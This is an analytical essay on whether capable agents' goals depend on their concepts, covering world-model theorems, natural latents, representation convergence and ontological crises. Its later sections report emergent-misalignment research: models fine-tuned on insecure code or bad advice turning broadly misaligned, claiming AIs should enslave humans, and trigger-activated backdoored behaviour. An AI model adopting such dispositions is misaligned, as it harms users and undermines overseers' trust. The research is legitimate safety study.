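Rather than ask how well a given representation serves many goals, one can ask what an agent must know if it serves them well. The argument for extra concepts relied on a theorem that general agents must have learned a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove it for an environment with these properties:

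- It has finitely many states, and the agent can observe the current state fully.
- The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal in this class, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only how the agent acts on different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states, with an error of at most

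√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible subgoals and see which it pursues. For example, someone might ask it to try starting a machine 100 times and to get either at most 30 starts or more than 30. Its choice would indicate whether it treats the chance of starting as above or below roughly 30 per cent.

If P is 1/2, n is 101 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.10, so even an unreliable agent must know a lot about its environment if it can pursue long sequences. The guarantee is weaker for rare events because the error can be large relative to their probability. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, a perfect agent's error could be as large as 0.014, so the agent might not know that the transition can happen.

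Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate on average. It became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

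The proof needs competence at only a small set of simple goals, and the resulting model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal about the same states. This counts against the asymmetry claim, since an agent that is good at a suitable range of ordinary tasks may already know all it needs to pursue an odd one. But the theorem takes the list of states as given. If the states are exact arrangements of coins, the agent must know how those arrangements change, but if they are only numbers of heads, the theorem implies nothing about individual coins. The goal also comes from outside the agent, so the theorem sets no limit on how much memory an agent needs to hold a goal of its own.

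The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with one narrow goal. The coin player with two clumsy actions, who wants as many heads as possible, always raises. It would do the same if raising worked only half the time, so nobody could work out from its behaviour how often its actions succeed. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal about the next step without its behaviour revealing any transition probabilities. Even where the theorem applies, it shows that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

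### Goals that the agent learns later

An older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), shows under strong assumptions that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. The theorem is often quoted as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves much less, since the controller's response could be the same in every state, which would hardly amount to a model.

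Wentworth published a strengthened version in 2021 in which the agent learns its goal only after it has stored a summary of its observations. It must then act using the summary alone. If the possible goals are varied enough, the summary must contain the probability of every state of the system, given the observations.

Suppose one set of observations makes rain tomorrow 30 per cent likely and another makes it 60 per cent likely, but an agent stores the same summary for both. If its goal turns out to be making money from a ticket that costs 45p and pays £1 if it rains, it should buy the ticket only in the second case, but it can't tell from the summary which case it is in. There is a bet like this for any two sets of observations that imply different probabilities. If two sets imply the same probabilities, the agent can safely store the same summary for both.

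An agent that doesn't yet know its goal need not store anything in case it later wants an even number of left-moving molecules in a water bottle, because nothing it can observe would help. But if it has mapped the heavy atoms in a diamond, it must keep the map in case its goal turns out to concern them. An agent that already knows it only wants diamonds can throw the map away. At the extreme of the trade-off in *Orthogonality is expensive*, an agent ready for every possible goal keeps everything, so a fine-detail goal would not require it to store any more information.

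## Whether different systems share concepts, and whether goals survive a change of concepts

The argument that non-natural goals need extra concepts assumes that capable systems share most of their other concepts. The results from reinforcement learning don't test this assumption, because the mathematics gives every agent the same list of states. Two agents that learn about the world for themselves might form quite different concepts. A single agent's concepts might also change as it learns more, and it would then have to work out what its old goal means in terms of the new ones.

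### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same environment and make identical predictions about two parts of it, X₁ and X₂. They may still explain those parts with different latent variables, because models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions. A latent variable, or latent, is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin.

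A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once you know Λ, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. X₁ is the first 1,000 tosses and X₂ is the rest. If the first batch has 700 heads, you should expect about 700 in the second, but if you already knew the bias, you would learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The bias therefore mediates between the batches. You can also estimate the bias from either batch to within about three percentage points, so redundancy holds approximately. The batches need to be large because a single toss gives very little information about the bias. The temperature of a gas is natural for similar reasons. You can measure it from any sizeable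 chunk of the gas, and chunks that are far apart have little else in common.

Wentworth and Lorell's basic theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. If both parts reveal a fact, a mediating latent must determine it, because that latent accounts for everything the parts have in common. For example, the second batch nearly settles whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, compared with 1 bit beforehand. The theorem then implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

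So if Alice uses a natural latent, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers as long as his satisfies mediation. No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, which satisfies mediation because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either part, which is the redundancy condition. If both of them use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

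Wentworth and Lorell also expect many kinds of system to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, which suits a system that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest variable that each part reveals, which suits a system that may lose some of its inputs. They offer these properties as a reason to expect convergence but don't prove that it happens.

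### What the theorem leaves open

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two villages, and their weather matches on nine days out of ten. An exact natural latent would have to be something you could determine without error from either village's weather alone, and nothing informative meets that condition. If Alice uses the first village's weather as her latent and Bob uses the second's, both latents satisfy mediation, but Bob's leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, out of an original 1 bit.

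The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, to agree on how to split the world into parts, and to explain the whole connection between those parts. An agent with limited resources may ignore part of that connection.

Even when all this holds, Bob may not have Alice's concept in any useful form. His latent for a box of gas could be the exact state of every molecule in half the box. He could calculate the temperature from that, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the calculation takes or how many bits it needs. The theorem is about what an agent could work out, whereas the asymmetry claim is about what an agent has to store and compute.

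The choice of parts can also make a non-natural goal look natural. One example is the agent that wants the heavier carbon atoms in a diamond to form a pattern. If X₁ is the left half of the stone and X₂ is the right half, neither half reveals the arrangement in the other, so the pattern fails the redundancy condition. If X₁ is instead the whole diamond today and X₂ is the whole diamond tomorrow, either one reveals the pattern because the atoms hardly move, and any latent that explains the whole connection between them must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about any system in which some things stay fixed while the rest gets scrambled. The theorem doesn't imply that a jeweller must know the pattern, because a jeweller makes no predictions about individual atoms. The parity of the number of molecules moving left in the wall of a water bottle fails the condition under either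 choice of parts, because it changes almost at once and no part of the wall reveals it.

### Measuring agreement between networks

Trained neural networks offer some evidence about how much real systems agree. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations in each. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and their positions have no shared meaning.

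Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that the representations of different networks are converging. They found that larger vision and language models measure the distance between items in more similar ways. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality.

One standard test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, researchers find the ten other images nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. They then count how many of those ten captions belong to the ten images. If the two models had nothing in common, about 1 per cent would match by chance.

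Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two problems with comparing such scores across models of different sizes. On several measures, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers score higher even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their own captions. They repeated the shuffling and the full comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced.

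Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. Before the correction, scores on linear CKA, which compares the similarities between all the items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. After the correction, this fell to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with nearest-neighbour measures.

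*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that linear CKA differs from the nearest-neighbour measure both in looking at all the items together and in comparing numerical similarities as well as which items go together. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole set but compares only which items go together. For each network, it connects all 1,024 items using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks have in common. All 204 pairs of networks scored better than chance, and larger models generally agreed more. Pairs that scored highly on nearest neighbours also tended to score highly on this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

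That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the new measure is partly another measure of neighbours. The shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. The measure also captures only one form of global structure, as You and colleagues say.

They also tested how well networks agree about distances by giving two networks less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two disagreed about its length. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained on average.

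| Credit if the lengths differ by 10 per cent | Agreement left, nearest neighbours | Agreement left, links |
|---|---|---|
| 91 per cent | 85.6 per cent | 83.0 per cent |
| 39 per cent | 39.2 per cent | 34.9 per cent |
| Less than 0.01 per cent | 5.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |

A stricter rule can only lower the score, so some fall was inevitable. But the advantage of larger models also faded as the rule became stricter, which is more telling. In 143 pairs of video and language models, You and colleagues found the same pattern.

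This is decent evidence that networks come to group things in similar ways, which is most of what an agent needs for a goal such as having many trees. It is weaker evidence about a goal such as making something as tree-like as possible, where distances matter. Such an agent would also care about very unusual objects, but the tests used ordinary pictures. As Gröger and colleagues point out, similarity scores have no absolute scale, so we can't infer from a score well above chance what proportion of two networks' concepts match. The language models in the image tests also date from 2023 or earlier, and more capable ones might agree more or less.

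### Different tasks are not different goals

The networks in these studies learned different tasks. Some vision models learned to name the object in a picture, and others to fill in missing patches or match pictures with captions. The language models learned mainly to predict text. None of them had to choose actions to achieve a goal, so the results show that systems with different data and tasks agree, but not that agents with different final goals would.

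Even the choice of task or data affects how similar networks are. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) argues that the training objective affects whether two networks that represent one set of images similarly also do so for others. To isolate the effect of data, the paper compares small image classifiers of one type, some trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and others on Places365, which shows scenes. Across 23 other sets of images, networks trained on a specialised domain were more consistent with one another. They may have found the same specialised solution rather than a general picture of reality.

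Researchers could test the premise more directly by putting agents with the same senses and abilities in the same environment and giving them unrelated rewards. They could then compare how the agents represent things that matter to neither reward. Similar representations would suggest that the agents had learned them because they were useful for planning.

### Whether the choice of summary depends on the observer

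Shared human data may explain much of the agreement between networks. People decide what to photograph and write about, and ordinary cameras record roughly the light human eyes see. Critics of the convergence hypotheses therefore argue that networks are converging on how the world appears to people at human scale. A network trained only on folding proteins or on the distribution of galaxies might have no concept that corresponds to a dog.

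A similar objection applies to gases, Wentworth's favourite example. Neon is mostly a mixture of a lighter and a heavier isotope. An observer who can't tell them apart can describe a box of neon by its energy, its volume and the total number of atoms, but an observer who can needs a separate count for each isotope. The two would also disagree about entropy, the usual measure of disorder. Suppose a partition separates the lighter neon from the heavier, at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes it. The observer who can distinguish the isotopes will calculate that the entropy goes up, while the other will calculate no change. More generally, calculating entropy in classical physics requires dividing the possible states into cells, and the laws of mechanics don't determine how large the cells should be.

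Wentworth regards the summary of a gas as a property of the gas, not of the observer. The neon example doesn't really refute him, because the first observer's summary is correct for every prediction that observer can check, and anyone with better instruments would discover the same two counts. Which summary an agent needs depends on its instruments, but the agent can't make up whatever summary it likes.

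The example limits the asymmetry claim. If an agent's instruments and abilities help determine which concepts it needs, a goal can be natural for one agent and non-natural for another. An agent that builds things atom by atom would probably have to keep track of isotopes anyway. It could want a diamond with heavy atoms in a particular pattern without needing a new kind of concept, although it would still have to store the pattern.

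### Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky expects different systems to share some kinds of concept more than others. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that this explains most of the difference between their views about AI. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's concepts, nobody could give it reliable instructions in human terms. Such an AI, if it wanted to keep humans around, might replace us with something that fitted its own concept of a human but took fewer resources. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right to reject the hypothesis at 10 to 20 per cent.

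In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky took a less sweeping position. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons belong to the purely predictive part of understanding nature. He expects less agreement about concepts of possible actions, and least about reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. An AI may have nothing like effort, so it might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

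He also suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether developers can reliably point a machine-learning system at any goal they choose, even if the system can represent that goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagree about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve it either.

If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, many human goals could be non-natural for an AI. One commenter gives the examples of wanting to be happy and wanting some control over one's own future, and contrasts them with a robot that only wants less blue in the universe. The robot's goal is pointless by our standards but would take fewer special concepts, so under the asymmetry claim, human-like goals would be more demanding.

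Another commenter replies that an AI would need a concept of human values if it had to predict people, much as a supermarket buyer may need the concept of a kosher animal. The commenter doesn't expect an AI to adopt human values just because it understands them.

### When an agent's own concepts change

The same problem of translation can arise within a single agent. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that states its goal in one ontology (the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world) and then adopts a better one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. It must then decide what its goal means before it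 can plan, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensory inputs, as AIXI does, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about the world outside it, and the agent might tamper with its inputs.

His own proposal is to translate each state s in the new ontology into the old one. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, and let U be the old utility function. The new utility function is then

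U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t)

which averages the old values over the old states that s might correspond to. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would from the new model. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

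De Blanc tested this on an agent that wanted to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent thought the corridor had four places in a row, and it could see only whether it was at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learned that there were five places. De Blanc's program matched each end with the same end in the old model, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. Because the right end in the new model matched the right end in the old one, the agent still wanted to stand there.

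The same translation works less well for some other goals. The table applies it to three goals, each worth 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 if it doesn't.

| Goal in the four-place model | Value of each of the five places, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the left half | 1, 1, about 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Stand in an even-numbered place | 0, 1, about 0.5, 0, 1 |

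The goal of standing at the right end translates perfectly, partly because the agent can see when it is there. The goal of standing in the left half leaves reasonable doubt about whether the middle counts. For the goal of standing in even-numbered places, the translation gives the highest value to the second and fifth places, but an agent that counted again would choose the second and fourth. It isn't clear which pair the agent should choose. Recombined goals like this one usually take little extra memory, but this one is fragile when its underlying concepts change.

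De Blanc presented his method as an ad hoc first attempt that would take too much computation for large models. In ten runs, his program found several solutions that it couldn't improve by small changes, and he reported the best.

### Taylor's argument from changing ontologies

Taylor uses ontological crises to argue against strong orthogonality. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and agents most naturally state their goals in terms of their ontology, so intelligence and goals are related through ontology. She knows of no satisfactory way to rescue an old goal in a new ontology, and suspects that any rescue would involve unnatural distortions. She would change her mind about this argument if someone found a satisfactory way. Even paperclips, she suggests, are most relevant to agents of around human intelligence and would seem less natural to much more intelligent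 ones.

The argument is strongest for agents that acquire a goal early and then learn a lot. It is weaker against an agent that starts with an accurate theory of physics and a goal stated in its terms, and such agents are enough for weak orthogonality. Some goals may make no sense in any realistic ontology. For instance, if there are no souls, an agent can't save them. But the thesis makes an exception for goals that nobody could achieve.

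Restating a goal in a new ontology also needn't change it. If every state in the new ontology corresponds to exactly one state in the old, the agent ranks outcomes as it did before. Its goal changes only where the agent has to choose how to translate it, as with the even-numbered places. The strength of Taylor's argument therefore depends on how often agents face such choices, and whether some goals require them more often than others.

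### Whether natural goals translate better

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives a reason to expect natural goals to translate better when an agent changes its theory of physics. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything that connects them, then the new theory's variables determine any natural latent that the old theory used. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in future theories.

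This lets de Blanc's agent keep its goal even though its old definition of temperature no longer works. Thermometers on opposite sides of a sealed room at equilibrium will show the same temperature. Any quantum theory that explains this agreement must determine the temperature, whatever it replaces classical atoms with.

Some fine-detail goals fare much worse when concepts change. Soto gives the example of an agent that cares where one particular gas particle will be. In quantum mechanics, two atoms of the same kind have no separate identities. After they collide closely enough, there is no fact about which is which, so the agent can't say what would count as success. Taylor mentions a similar case in humans, where some people think that being the same person depends on having the same atoms, and then meet the objection that they are distinguishing between identical configurations.

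Yudkowsky's goal about the hash of the universe is even more fragile. The hash depends on how someone writes down the universe's state, so recording the same facts in different units would change it. To keep the same goal, an agent would always have to write down the state in exactly the same way.

But the pattern of heavy atoms in a diamond would translate well into a new theory. An agent that thought of heavy atoms as slightly heavier balls could learn about neutrons and restate its goal using the number of neutrons in each atom. A detail can survive a change of theory if it lasts and has effects that any good theory has to explain, even if nobody else cares about it.

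Natural goals can also run into trouble, because the theorem covers only cases in which the old theory made correct predictions. Newtonian mass is an example. In relativity, one can define mass so that it stays the same when an object speeds up, or so that it increases. The two definitions agree almost exactly at everyday speeds, but at 87 per cent of the speed of light the second gives about twice as much mass as the first. An agent that wants a tonne of lead on a shelf never has to choose between them, but one that wants as much mass as possible has to decide whether making things go faster counts. Maximising a quantity often leads to extreme cases, so a natural goal with no limit may turn out to be more ambiguous than an odd but modest one.

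### Keeping the old concepts

An agent doesn't have to restate its goal each time it improves its model of physics. It could keep the old model and a translation from new states to old ones, and use them to work out how well it is doing. This works for odd goals as well as natural ones, provided a good translation exists. Keeping and using both takes memory and computation, but an agent paid to pursue the old goal would have to do the same work, so this work counts as part of the goal's difficulty under the test of the alien who pays for paperclips.

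Natural goals still have an advantage here, because agents often keep old natural concepts for other reasons. Engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics, and chemists who use quantum theory still talk about temperature. An agent with a goal stated in those terms can use translations it already has. If its goal needs a concept of its own, the agent has to work out a translation just for that goal.

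Armstrong (2017), in *Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals*, gives a reason to think any capable agent can make such translations. Suppose an AI has to program a second agent to protect it while it pursues its goal. The second agent will need to understand the physical world well and be able to cope if physics turns out to differ from what the AI thought. Armstrong concludes that an AI will have instrumental goals that are well grounded, meaning firmly connected to things in the world, even if its final goal is not.

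Armstrong's example is an AI with the goal "make humans\* happy\*", where the asterisks mark badly defined versions of the ordinary concepts. To function at all, the AI would also need an accurate concept of humans. Armstrong wonders whether a designer could use that concept to replace "human\*" with "human" in the AI's goal, but he isn't sure how. A commenter asked how the AI would have learned enough to give the second agent well-grounded goals, and what those goals would be grounded in.

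If Armstrong is right, a non-natural final goal doesn't require a special ability to cope with changes of ontology, because instrumental reasoning already requires that ability. But the AI's accurate concept of humans doesn't settle what "human\*" means. The AI could keep correcting its concept of humans for practical reasons and never correct "human\*", since a mistake about "human\*" would not make its other plans fail. An agent whose goal uses its working concept of humans gets those corrections without extra effort, but its goal changes slightly each time the concept does.

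## Language models trained toward narrow or unusual aims

Researchers can also compare aims by training a network toward each and seeing which it learns more easily. A language model is a network that has learned to predict text, and it acquires many concepts in the process. Fine-tuning then changes its behaviour through further training on a much smaller set of examples. If the asymmetry claim holds for these models, fine-tuning should more easily produce behaviour that fits the model's existing concepts than behaviour that doesn't.

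### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AIs should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology.

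The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning but gave them 20 per cent of the time afterwards. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after fine-tuning, while weaker models almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate for GPT-4o was only 6 per cent on a list of 48 questions fixed in advance.

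Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. They also found the effect after fine-tuning on number sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. A model instructed to be "evil and misaligned" had generated the sequences, but the fine-tuning examples left out those instructions.

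These experiments are about likelihood. The examples were compatible with a narrow bad habit, but training produced a broad one.

### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow habit

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the Alignment Forum, Turner and Soligo investigated why training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misaligned more broadly. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, after which it gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

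Adding good advice on other subjects didn't prevent broad misalignment, which appeared even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The broad misalignment went away only when Turner and Soligo cut the bad advice to about a twelfth of the examples, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

They succeeded by penalising the model for any change in its behaviour on other subjects. GPT-4o wrote a close counterpart to each medical example on a subject such as finance. Training then minimised

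loss on the bad medical advice + λ × D

where D is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on the non-medical examples. KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Some models trained with a smaller λ looked narrowly misaligned but became broadly misaligned when Turner and Soligo scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had therefore learned broad misalignment in a weakened form. The models trained with a larger λ stayed narrow.

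A narrowly bad adviser is therefore possible, and it doesn't need more parameters than a broadly bad one. Turner and Soligo trained both kinds with add-ons of the same size. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of numbers that the network adds to its internal activity. Since the network adds the same list on every subject, its later layers must already be able to respond differently to medical questions than to others.

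Turner and Soligo then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways. They first scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical examples. The narrow solution usually required a larger change to the network to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the broad solution's.

They also mixed noise into each solution using the formula

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

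where x is the list of learned numbers, y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. When ε is 0.6, for example, 80 per cent of x remains. The narrow solution got worse faster as the noise increased.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and kept training them on the bad medical advice. The models went back to being broadly misaligned.

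We would expect the narrow solution to fit the medical examples less well than the broad one, because its training also had to satisfy the penalty. The return to broad misalignment is better evidence than this difference in loss, because it shows that training doesn't stay at the narrow solution even when it starts there. But when Turner and Soligo added the penalty to a broadly misaligned model, it eventually learned the narrow solution.

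The broad solution changed the network's parameters less than the narrow solution did, but it changed the network's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions. Turner and Soligo suggest that the network already represents misalignment well, so a small change in that direction has an unusually large effect.

### Why the broad habit fits the medical examples better

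One reader of the post found it odd that a policy of being "cartoonishly evil" does better at giving bad medical advice than a policy of giving bad advice only on medical questions. One of the researchers replied that the narrow policy has to check whether each question is medical, and training penalizes occasional failures of that check very heavily. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer, so it is very large when that probability is close to zero.

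Here is an invented example in which the narrow model's check fails on one medical question in twenty:

| | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad answer when the check works | No check needed: always 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the bad answer when the check fails | – | 0.01 |
| Average probability of the bad answer | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Average loss | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The narrow model gives the bad answer a higher probability on average, but its loss is 50% higher. The researcher offered this as an intuition rather than a finding. The reader wasn't convinced that the check would fail so often, since language models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

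Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model can imitate such data by changing its personality slightly, which the reader thought was easier than learning a rule about when to change it. In this reader's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data and training than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only to users with a password. Models can still learn such conditions, as Betley and colleagues showed by training models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

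Turner and Soligo's experiment is the nearest available test of the asymmetry claim because it compares a broad and a narrow aim in the same network, trained on the same bad advice. The broad aim is clearly easier to learn. But the narrow aim, "give bad advice, but only about medicine", is like a recombined goal and doesn't require a new concept, since the model already has concepts of medicine and bad advice. In the earlier coin examples, an odd rule about existing concepts took little extra memory. That seems to be true here too, given that the add-ons were the same size, but the rule is still hard to learn and to maintain during training.

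A closer test would use a condition that matches no concept the model has. For instance, researchers could train a model to give bad advice only when the question contains an even number of letters. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, so this would be more like a fine-detail goal. If this condition were much harder to learn than "only about medicine", the lack of a concept would be a likely reason.

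### Concepts the model already has

Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning seems to use something already in the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for this in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. The autoencoder was trained on the activity of the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The feature that best steered the original GPT-4o towards misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

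In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Broad malice may therefore be easy for a language model to learn because people have written so much about it.

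Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this by removing the concept. He had a model read the same text twice, once with the speaker introduced as reckless and once as cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from its idea of who was speaking. These differences overlapped across four unrelated subjects about 650 times as much as chance would predict.

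Nadaf then blocked this part of the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random part with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the reckless direction to a model without this fine-tuning caused misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of its answers.

But blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the subject it was training on. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one field may itself be part of the same disposition. If so, the narrow habit requires the same concept as the broad one plus a restriction to one field, which would help explain why the narrow habit is harder to learn. The experiment doesn't establish this, however, because Nadaf measured both habits with the same kind of alignment score, and anything that made the model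 better behaved in general would reduce both. He also studied only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

### Models that learn the narrow habit first

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and tried different schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. No schedule produced a model that behaved much better and fitted the training data equally well. They also cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which again found the broad solution easier to learn than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability.

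Schreiber and Goldstein disagree that broad misalignment is hard to avoid. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code and compared each with a version fine-tuned on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were more misaligned than their secure-code versions in both training runs. Where the effect appeared, models had already learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure-code skill by the last checkpoint before it became detectable, though in one run they had learned only 75 per cent.

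A model can learn most of a narrow habit before it shows broad misalignment, so stopping training early can avoid the misalignment. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from training a model with 32 billion parameters, because it was still getting better at writing insecure code after its misalignment became noticeable.

An early checkpoint might also contain the broad habit in a weak form, like the models that Turner and Soligo trained with too small a penalty. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence on this is mixed. With prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, one of their early-stopped models acted much like its fully trained version, and the other did about as well as its secure-code version. Scaling up the changes in the early checkpoints, as Turner and Soligo did, would be a useful further test.

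Fine-tuning in general may also cause some broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Even the most upvoted answers made the models somewhat misaligned, though the most downvoted answers had a larger effect. When Nadaf fine-tuned his model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the same code was presented as educational. This is the reverse of the original result, although he did find the expected difference when he measured the first training step.

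### Whether these models have a goal

These experiments test the asymmetry claim indirectly, because a tendency to answer questions badly is not a final goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". The models aren't making plans to cause harm and choosing the most effective one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the broad behaviour varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

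Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, checked whether such models even give consistent answers. They asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread of the answers by the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two incompatible positions, H is 0.69.

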